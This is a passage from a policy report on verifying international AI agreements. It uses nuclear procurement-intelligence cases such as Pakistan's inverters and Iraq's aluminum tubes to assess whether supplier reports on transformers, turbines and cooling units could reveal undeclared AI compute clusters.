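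An importing state can reduce its risk of detection by making equipment at home, as Iraq tried to do in its nuclear program. Foreign manufacturers sometimes build the factory. China XD, for example, has a subsidiary in Egypt that makes transformers and switchgear for up to 550 kV, so an Egyptian buyer could order locally. The finished transformer would not appear in import statistics, but the parent company in China would probably still know what the plant had made and which parts it had imported.

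## The record of procurement intelligence in nuclear cases

Procurement intelligence means working out what a buyer is building from what it buys. Governments have used it for decades to look for secret nuclear weapons programs, with mixed results. Purchases pointed to Pakistan's uranium enrichment program in the 1970s, and in 2003 Western governments intercepted enrichment equipment on its way to Libya. But analysts missed much of Iraq's program before 1991, and ten years later a purchase led most American intelligence agencies to believe in an Iraqi program that did not exist.

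Most of these purchases were, or seemed to be, for gas centrifuges. A centrifuge enriches uranium, meaning it raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. It spins uranium gas in a tube called a rotor, which moves the heavier atoms toward the wall. One machine separates very little, so a weapons program needs thousands.

### Pakistan's inverters

A centrifuge has to spin much faster than mains current can drive it. A simple alternating-current motor on a 50-hertz supply turns at most 3,000 times a minute, but an inverter lets it turn faster by supplying current at a higher frequency.

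In 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan wanted inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi from Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, the British arm of an American company. In *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, Locke (1978) of the US State Department passed on a paper in which the British admitted that they had suspected a centrifuge plant at the time but had found no law that would let them stop the sale. By March 1978, Pakistan had asked for more inverters with a slightly different specification, and British experts were more confident that the inverters were for centrifuges. Locke told the British that Washington had no information about centrifuge work in Pakistan. A sales inquiry had therefore given Britain a lead that the United States apparently lacked.

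Britain was slow to act on intelligence about Pakistan's purchases. In July 1978, a minister confirmed in Hansard (1978), the record of British parliamentary debates, that centrifuge equipment had not been under export control when a German company bought inverters for Pakistan. A consignment from Emerson left the port of Tilbury the following month. Frank Allaun, a member of Parliament, later complained in Hansard (1979) that the government had told him the consignment was not relevant to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program.

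The government finally brought inverters under control on November 9, 1978. According to Hansard (1979), the rule covered those with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. For a simple motor, that corresponds to:

600 × 60 = 36,000 turns a minute

2,000 × 60 = 120,000 turns a minute

Some industrial machines also run that fast, but the frequency rules out most ordinary uses. Allaun said a third of the order had already shipped, and the rest was finished and still in the factory.

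Some people involved doubted that controls would work. Nonproarchive's *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), from an online archive of nuclear documents, summarises a letter objecting that inverters had many industrial uses, that several countries made them and that a refusal might only delay Pakistan. Nonproarchive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) covers another objection, that Pakistan already had similar inverters and engineers who could repair them, and knew enough about the design to have an ordinary electronics company make copies.

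Efforts to block Pakistan's purchases of enrichment equipment may have delayed its nuclear program, but they did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes how Britain asked other supplier countries to block sales of inverters, which their shared list of nuclear goods did not cover. Over the next three years, the United States sent about 300 diplomatic requests to stop sensitive exports to Pakistan. The US arms control agency claimed that tighter controls delayed Pakistan's enrichment program by two years, but it was assessing its own government's campaign.

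The publicity did make the supplier more careful. Nonproarchive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) describes a meeting at which Emerson itself told the British energy department about another possible order for Pakistan. The company had lost money on the earlier contract and was willing to fill the new order, but it knew how bad the sale would look if it became public.

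### The shipment to Libya

In October 2003, Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto. It was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. A Malaysian company had made the parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's centrifuge program. The company said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons program. Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since the spring, so the seizure was probably only part of the reason.

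American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network, so they knew which ship to stop. Purchase records alone might not have been enough, since the manufacturer had a plausible civilian explanation and the parts travelled through a busy trading port. Even with inside information, the searchers missed a container of centrifuge parts on the same ship. The container reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

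### Iraq's electromagnets

Before 1991, Iraq put much of its effort into a different method of enrichment, electromagnetic isotope separation. Magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the lighter and heavier atoms land in separate collectors. The United States enriched uranium this way during the Second World War, then abandoned the method as inefficient. Few people expected anyone to revive it, and much of the equipment Iraq used was not on the export control lists.

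In November 1990, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. The *Case Study* published in March 2005 by the presidential WMD Commission describes the agencies' surprise after the Gulf War at how many enrichment methods Iraq had been pursuing.

A search based on lists of sensitive goods is weakest against a buyer who will accept an inferior method. The owner of an undeclared cluster could similarly use air-cooled servers, which need no coolant distribution units (CDUs).

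The surprise of 1991 also shaped how analysts read later evidence. By 2002, they were worried about underestimating Iraq again.

### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes if they were wider than 75 mm, because they could have nuclear uses. That summer, foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000 tubes, so analysts had samples to measure.

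The table compares the tubes with Iraq's Nasser 81 artillery rocket and with rotors designed by two centrifuge pioneers, Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams. The Zippe column shows the version of his rotor closest to the tubes.

| | Tubes Iraq sought | Nasser 81 rocket | Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aluminum alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | 2000 series | Duraluminum |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
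| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | About 900 mm |

The tubes match the rocket on every listed specification. Iraq had declared the rocket's dimensions to inspectors in 1996, years before the dispute.

The CIA nevertheless concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. Its analysts noted that the inner diameter was close to that of Zippe's rotor and that the length and wall thickness were similar to those of a Beams rotor. But a centrifuge has to follow one design, and when Energy Department analysts asked the CIA which one it thought Iraq was building, the CIA would not speculate. A CIA chart also gave the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor as 2.8 mm. The Energy Department analysts checked with Zippe, who said it was no more than 1 mm.

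By May 2001, the government's main centrifuge experts, at the Energy Department, had found that the tubes fitted the rocket. They also thought the tubes would make poor rotors. The thick wall would roughly triple a rotor's weight, and the diameter was about half that of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. The commission reports that Iraq's best earlier prototype could separate four to five times as much uranium as a machine built from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to produce enough uranium for one weapon a year.

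An Energy Department paper released by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that Iraq had declared a stock of over 65,000 such tubes in 1996. The two sides read almost every other piece of evidence differently too:

| Evidence | The CIA's reading | The objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alloy | Costlier than rockets need | Fourteen other countries used it in rockets |
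| Tight manufacturing tolerances | Too precise for rockets | Looser than those for Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision |
| A price of up to $17.50 per tube | A sign of high national priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube |
| Purchases through front companies | An attempt to hide a nuclear use | Iraq had to hide any purchase of these tubes, whatever they were for |
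| A protective coating | Something Iraq thought rotors needed | Unnecessary for rotors, but useful for rockets stored outdoors |
| An order for 60,000 | Extra tubes to allow for rejects | Too many for a centrifuge program, but Iraq had held 160,000 for rockets in 1989 |

The CIA also paid contractors to spin the tubes. It first reported that one had run at 90,000 turns a minute for two hours, then corrected this to 65 minutes. In 31 tests, only that tube reached 90,000 without visible damage. Three others went slightly faster and deformed. The Energy Department argued that a rotor needs a safety margin of about 20% to run at that speed for years, so it would have to survive about 108,000 turns a minute.

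### From the estimate to the inspections

In October 2002, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment. Most judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. They cited the tubes as "compelling evidence". The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both judgments. The Energy Department rejected the claim about the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

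Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, after four years away. They found a factory making the rockets, with about 13,000 already finished. Many of the older tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq now wanted a protective coating.

IAEA inspectors could explain why the tubes Iraq tried to buy had such tight tolerances. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA director general's statement to the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003, traces the tolerances to the 1980s, when Iraqi engineers measured a few imported rockets and tried to copy them. The copies worked badly, and a series of committees changed the specifications. Iraq handed over design documents, purchase records and minutes of meetings, which let the inspectors match changes in the design to changes in what Iraq asked suppliers for. They concluded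 that the tubes were not likely to be for centrifuges.

The inspectors took 100 days to resolve a question that American agencies had argued about for nearly two years. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later.

Both later American inquiries agreed with the inspectors. According to Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the information the agencies already had pointed to rockets. The commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had failed on a largely technical question whose key facts "were known or knowable."

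The innocent explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, left some details unexplained. Postwar investigators found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while trying to import better ones. They attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of senior officials. An analyst who waited for an explanation that fitted every detail would have kept suspecting Iraq even after seeing the rocket factory.

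### Where the reasoning failed

The CIA's analysts focused on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they could, after modification. The analysts neglected the other half of the likelihood ratio, which was how well the tubes suited rockets.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had published them within the government in August 2001. The Nasser 81 was a copy of the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The commission found that the CIA rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

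The secrecy of the purchase should have carried almost no weight as evidence, because Iraq would have hidden it whether it was for rockets or a nuclear program. Iraq used front companies even for goods it could buy legally. Some analysts went further and dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. They then treated evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, so nothing Iraq said or did could count against the nuclear theory.

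The CIA also excluded critics from its technical work. It ran the spin tests without the Energy Department, and its outside contractors wrote a supporting paper in a day, using only material the CIA had given them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified that he had not heard about the dispute until mid-September 2002, about a year and a half after it began. The estimate included the dissenters' arguments, but most of the agencies that outvoted them knew less about centrifuges.

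The absence of some purchases was also informative. Each centrifuge needs end caps, bearings and a casing as well as a rotor, and the CIA had no reports of Iraq seeking these by the thousand. It did have reports about magnets and balancing machines, which have many uses. The Energy Department relied on those reports, along with a story about uranium from Niger, when it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its program. Nothing tied the magnets to nuclear work, and the documents behind the Niger story were forged. The commission called the department's position flawed, and one of its analysts admitted that the department had not wanted to contradict the main conclusion just before a war.

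Sales to Iraq also provide a rare real-world base rate. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) covers the agency's review of 9,965 communications about proposed sales between May 2002 and March 2003. Nine involved prohibited items, or about one in 1,100, even though Iraq was under sanctions for its weapons programs. The figure leaves out secret purchases, and a prohibited item may still have an innocent use.

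### Nuclear and electrical equipment compared

| | Centrifuge equipment | Large power transformers | CDUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other uses | Few, for the most specialised parts | Grids, power stations, factories | Scientific computers, ordinary cloud data centers |
| Revealing details | Frequency, dimensions, tolerances | None specific to AI | Cooling capacity |
| Number needed | Thousands of machines | Three for the reference cluster | 100 to 200 for the reference cluster |
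| Time available to buy them | Many years, in small lots | One order | About a year, if the owner wants to start promptly |
| What a satellite can check | Often only the outside of an ordinary building | The substation | The outdoor cooling equipment |

The specification of a centrifuge part can rule out most other buyers. Pakistan's inverters were suspicious because of their frequency, whereas a wind farm could order the same transformers as the reference cluster. The American agencies misread a purchase even though they had a detailed specification, a suspicious buyer and samples to test, and an analyst with only a transformer order has much less evidence.

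Secrecy and high prices would be just as misleading in the search for undeclared AI clusters. Ordinary data center projects are often secretive, and many legitimate buyers pay extra for early delivery, so these signs would barely change the odds that a buyer is hiding a cluster.

The Medusa episode suggests a better test. An analyst who suspects an order for three transformers should find out what the nearest planned wind farm, factory or substation needs and compare the specifications. If they match, the ordinary project is the more likely explanation, even though the transformers could also supply a cluster.

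The cluster's size helps the monitor. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one weapon a year can fit in an ordinary industrial building and run on well under 1 MW. The reference cluster draws 250 MW, and its owner needs transformers, CDUs and chips within a few years of each other, while a centrifuge program can collect parts slowly. The British described Pakistan's purchases as "piecemeal", according to the Wilson Center. If a monitor can see CDU sales and finds that the buyer of a suspicious set of transformers has ordered none, that is evidence against a liquid-cooled cluster, just as the missing bearings and end caps were evidence against centrifuges.

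Satellite images can also settle some questions much sooner for AI clusters than for nuclear programs. The commission found that images helped little with Iraq's nuclear program, because a new building at a suspect site could have had many purposes. For a suspected AI cluster, an image of the transformers' delivery address could show a wind farm, which would probably end the inquiry, or rows of coolers beside large halls, which would justify an inspection.

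A dispute like the one over the tubes could arise even if everyone agreed that a building was a data center. Almost any large data center could hold AI chips, just as the tubes could have become rotors. Its owner might say that it served ordinary cloud customers, and a suspicious government might call that a cover story. Images and equipment orders would not settle the argument. Inspectors would have to go inside, as they did at the rocket factory, and check the owner's explanation against its purchase records.

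## Reporting and customer checks by suppliers

Inspectors in Iraq could check the rocket explanation partly because Iraq gave them its purchase records. No international rule requires the makers of transformers, turbines or cooling equipment to tell a monitor what they sell. Governments could model one on the existing rules for nuclear equipment, explosive chemicals or bank accounts.

### What proposals for AI agreements ask of suppliers

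*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists information from data center suppliers as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, which are too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on alone. It argues that they can still help because evading them may leave other evidence. For example, an owner who hid a data center under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one there, and someone at that company might reveal it. An owner who avoided transformer makers that report their sales would have to use a broker or an unfamiliar factory.

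Koopmanschap and Barten categorize the policies in eight proposals, including that one. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include monitoring of power consumption and two include financial intelligence. No category covers purchases of electrical or cooling equipment, although the paper mentions sales records in passing as a way to locate data centers.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes closest to a duty to report sales. Governments would collect several years of sales records from companies that sell AI chips, servers and racks, and foreign inspectors could check samples. This would not cover transformers or CDUs, but the draft also protects suppliers who report violations and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them. An employee of a transformer maker could therefore report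 an order despite bid terms that normally require secrecy, but only if the order seemed suspicious.

Two other proposals do not involve equipment makers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using information about a country's power grid to check whether it has declared all its data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), suggests that banks could flag large purchases of specialised AI hardware and compare them with customs data.

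Research from 2026 has focused on physical signs. Parshall relies on electricity meters, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal a submerged site.

### Reporting rules that already exist

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Governments of exporting countries | Any export of listed nuclear equipment | 60 days after the end of each quarter |
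| EU explosives precursors law | Shops, wholesalers and online marketplaces | A suspicious purchase, or attempted purchase, of a listed chemical in any amount | 24 hours |
| US suspicious activity reports | Banks | A suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more | Usually 30 days |

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA extra access to information and sites, and about 140 countries have one in force. Export reports under the protocol give the type and quantity of listed equipment, the date, and the place where the buyer intends to use it. The agency can then ask the importing government to confirm the details. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often they have exposed a secret purchase. The equipment list leaves out many ordinary industrial goods that a nuclear program needs.

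The IAEA tries to fill that gap through voluntary contacts with companies, which it expanded after A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed in 2004. With their governments' consent, companies tell the agency about suspicious inquiries, including orders they have refused. Export reports don't include refused orders, but a refusal may mean that the buyer is looking for another supplier.

The EU law covers chemicals such as hydrogen peroxide and acetone. Sellers must look for warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain the intended use or wants an unusual quantity. Reports from sellers have led to arrests. In 2015, staff at a German shop reported a couple who had bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide under a false name, and police found a pipe bomb at their home. This case does not show how many dangerous purchases go unreported.

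Banks collect more information about their customers. They have to identify the people behind a company, typically anyone who owns at least 25% of it, and ask what the account is for. Wasil and colleagues describe a bank's report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to several arrests and the seizure of over $100 million. But American banks and other financial companies file more than 4 million suspicious activity reports a year. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby, surveyed banks and found in 2018 that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. Banks can face penalties for missing a crime, so they have good reason to report too much.

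Requiring suppliers to report only suspicious orders would work poorly for transformers. A shop assistant can see that three litres of concentrated peroxide is an odd purchase, but a salesperson has no reason to question an order for three 150 MVA transformers. Suppliers would therefore have to report every large order, as governments do under the Additional Protocol, and let someone else judge which ones are suspicious.

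### What export controls cover

Export controls already require some suppliers to check their customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), data centers, their customers and their suppliers must all carry out such checks if they want access to controlled technology. For an AI data center, the controlled technology is mainly chips and servers.

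The main international control lists generally leave out ordinary power transformers, switchgear, diesel generators, chillers and CDUs. They include some electrical equipment with nuclear uses, such as inverters that can supply 600 hertz or more, but a data center's UPS units run at 50 or 60 hertz. The lists also cover some aircraft and naval gas turbine engines and the technology for making the hottest parts of gas turbines, but a complete turbine for an ordinary power station usually needs no licence.

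Under sanctions, American exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to send almost any machinery or electrical equipment to Russia. They also usually need one to sell an ordinary transformer to a company on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the government considers a security risk. These rules require exporters to check whether the buyer is under sanctions, but not whether the transformer will supply an undeclared cluster. They also do not apply to domestic sales, which account for most large transformers.

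US arms export controls offer a stricter model. Under a program called Blue Lantern, US officials may check a foreign buyer before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. A similar check after delivery could have revealed that Siemens's turbines had gone to Crimea instead of Taman.

### A possible scheme

A reporting scheme for undeclared clusters could cover four kinds of equipment:

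| Equipment | Orders to report | Reporting companies | Orders a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers | Any unit of 100 MVA or more | About 130 makers | About 3,800 |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | Any unit of 100 MW or more | About 10 makers | Up to 240 |
| Gas engines, small turbines and fuel cells | 50 MW or more for one buyer in a year | Several dozen makers and rental companies | Probably hundreds |
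| CDUs | 5 MW of cooling or more for one buyer in a year | Perhaps 50 makers | About 1,200 |

The list leaves out breakers, chillers and small transformers because they would add many reports but little evidence. The CDU threshold is low enough to cover each 10 MW site of a divided cluster. An owner could stay under the transformer threshold by buying four 90 MVA units, so the rule could also cover units of 60 to 100 MVA when the orders for one site total 200 MVA within a year.

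The supplier would report within 30 days of a firm order and again on delivery. Each report would give the serial numbers (once assigned), the rating, the buyer, the people who control the buyer, the end user and the exact site. The supplier would not have to report a slot reservation until it became a firm order. A utility that ordered transformers before deciding where to install them would have to report the site within 30 days of choosing it. The supplier would also report any customer who refused to name a site, even if the supplier turned down the order.

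Anyone who resold, rented out or moved the equipment would have the same duty as the maker. Otherwise, turbines like those Fermi America took over from a gas exporter would stay in the records under the wrong owner. The rule would also have to cover transfers within a company, because a group such as TBEA can supply its own sites without making a sale.

National agencies would collect the reports and pass them to an international technical body. Its staff would compare each address in the reports with the register of declared data centers and with known substations, power stations and factories. If the address matched nothing, they would ask the government there for an explanation and buy a satellite image. They would request an inspection only if neither settled the matter.

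### How many reports there would be

Nobody seems to publish a world count of transformers above 100 MVA, but two rough methods give similar answers. One starts from Christoffersen's estimate of world demand above 10 MVA. If 60% of that capacity is in units of 100 MVA or more, and these average 250 MVA:

2,672 GVA × 0.6 ÷ 0.25 GVA = about 6,400 transformers a year

The other estimate starts from one manufacturer's figure for US demand in 2012, which was 400 to 600 large transformers a year. The United States uses about a seventh of the world's electricity, which suggests worldwide demand of 2,800 to 4,200 a year at that time. Allowing for growth since then, 5,000 is a reasonable working figure. At about 1.3 units per order, that is about 3,800 orders a year, or about 30 for each of the 130 makers.

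Turbines are easier to count. Factories can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year, or 200 to 240 machines if they average 250 MW each. The CDU figure is the least certain. It assumes that liquid cooling costs $500,000 per megawatt, so $12 billion of sales would cool 24,000 MW of computers, and that the average order covers 20 MW.

Suppliers would file about 10,500 reports a year, assuming two reports for each order and leaving out the small generators. If each report took four hours at $100 an hour, they would cost about $4.2 million in total, less than 0.01% of yearly spending on large transformers. The technical body could probably process the reports with fewer than ten analysts, although satellite images and inspections would cost extra.

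The earlier example assumed 2,000 transformer orders, one of them for an undeclared cluster. With 3,800 orders and the same 5% false-alarm rate, the address check would produce about 190 false leads, and each flagged order would have a 0.5% chance of being for the undeclared cluster. If the analysts also had the CDU reports, about eight false leads would remain and the chance would rise to roughly 9%. Transformer reports alone would therefore have limited use, and a government that could get only one kind of report should probably ask for CDU reports.

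### Trade secrets and the security of the grid

Suppliers would object that their order books would show competitors where they are winning business. They would not need to report prices or designs, and MIRI's draft treaty cites a rule requiring the IAEA to protect commercial secrets. But the draft would also require the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. A South Korean transformer maker would then be giving its customer list to two governments whose own companies compete with it. A supplier scheme would need a narrower rule, such as sharing only the orders that remain unexplained.

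Grid security may be an even stronger objection. Together, the reports would map the world's most important substations, including the exact transformers a saboteur would need to destroy. Harack and colleagues point out that a state may not want to reveal details of its grid. They suggest that both sides could feed their data into a computer they both trust, which would reveal only the result of the comparison. With supplier reports, the computer could show, for example, that 12 transformers had no matching site without revealing where the others were.

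Even that comparison could leak information. Harack and colleagues warn that the inspecting side could choose its inputs to learn more than it should. For instance, it could submit one suspected military substation at a time and see whether the computer found a match. Limiting the number of comparisons would make this harder. The inspected side might also learn what the inspecting side already knew.

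### The burden on utilities

Utilities would have the most records to keep because they buy most large transformers. But a utility that received 40 transformers a year would have only 40 locations to report. At four hours each, that would take one person about a month.

Utilities also have experience looking for suspicious customers. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, in Canada, compared readings from about 9,000 devices to find illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%. Each farm used roughly 20 to 40 kW, while the reference cluster would use 250 MW, thousands of times more. If the utility was honest, meter data would probably reveal a grid-connected cluster more reliably than equipment reports would, but only after the computers had started running. Parshall doesn't cover sites that generate their own power, where turbine and engine reports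 would help most.

### Makers in countries that refuse

China probably has about 30% of the world's capacity to make large transformers, so a reporting scheme without China would have a serious gap. Participating countries could reduce that gap by making their own importers report whatever they bought, wherever it was made. A buyer in Mexico, for example, would then have to report a Chinese transformer as well as a Spanish one.

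Supplier reporting would not cover sales inside a country that refused to take part. If China stayed out, the scheme could reveal private clusters and clusters in participating countries, but hardly any in China. It would work better under an agreement like MIRI's, which the United States and China would lead together. Even then, a government hiding a cluster could order a state-owned maker to leave three transformers out of its reports. Inspectors could look for gaps in the serial numbers, but a factory that knew about the check could number those transformers in a separate series.

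### Political misuse

A government could also use reports against a rival, by leaking the rival's unexplained orders or treating each one as proof of cheating. Similar problems can arise within a country. According to Parshall, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice.

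MIRI's draft treaty would help by limiting each country to 20 challenge inspections a year and requiring the Executive Council to approve each one by consensus. If a quarter of the 190 flagged orders were in one country, inspectors could visit fewer than half of them that year, so they would have to rule out most by other means first. But the United States and China would be the council's initial members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would be suspicious, although a government might also refuse in order to protect a military laboratory.

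### Compared with tracking the chips

The equipment scheme needs reports from about 190 companies, even without the makers of small generators. Tracking chips involves far fewer manufacturers. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that a monitor would have to watch.

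A chip report is also much stronger evidence than a report of power or cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates, whereas more than 80% of data center power in 2024 went to computing other than AI. Electrical transformers are even further removed, since most aren't used for computing at all.

Chip tracking also works for small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty rates supply chain records for AI hardware as very useful for international verification of clusters as small as 16 H100s, but rates power monitoring as highly only for clusters of 10,000 or more. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. Its owner would appear in the equipment reports for an order of coolant distribution units at most.

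Equipment thresholds would also go out of date. Scher and Thiergart put the yearly improvement in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times. If that continued for five years, the reference cluster's computing performance would need much less power:

200 MW ÷ 1.6⁵ = about 19 MW

A site of that size would not need a large power transformer. Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then receive far more reports about ordinary buyers.

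Equipment reports would be most useful for finding chips that chip tracking has already missed. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden chips that already existed when an agreement began. Perhaps a million leading chips could be hard to trace at that point, including smuggled ones. The operator of a cluster that already held such chips would have bought its transformers and CDUs before the reporting rule existed, so suppliers would need to report past sales too. Five years of transformer records would mean up to 19,000 more orders to check. CDU records would be a better place to start, because the CDU market was very small until recently and few of the older orders would have been large.

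Having both systems helps more if they miss different clusters. Suppose that chip tracking misses 10% of undeclared clusters and equipment reports miss 60%. If the failures were independent, only 6% would escape both. Independence may be nearly right for a private owner who has smuggled chips but buys transformers from an ordinary maker. A government with its own chip factories and transformer makers would probably evade both systems, so the equipment reports would add very little.
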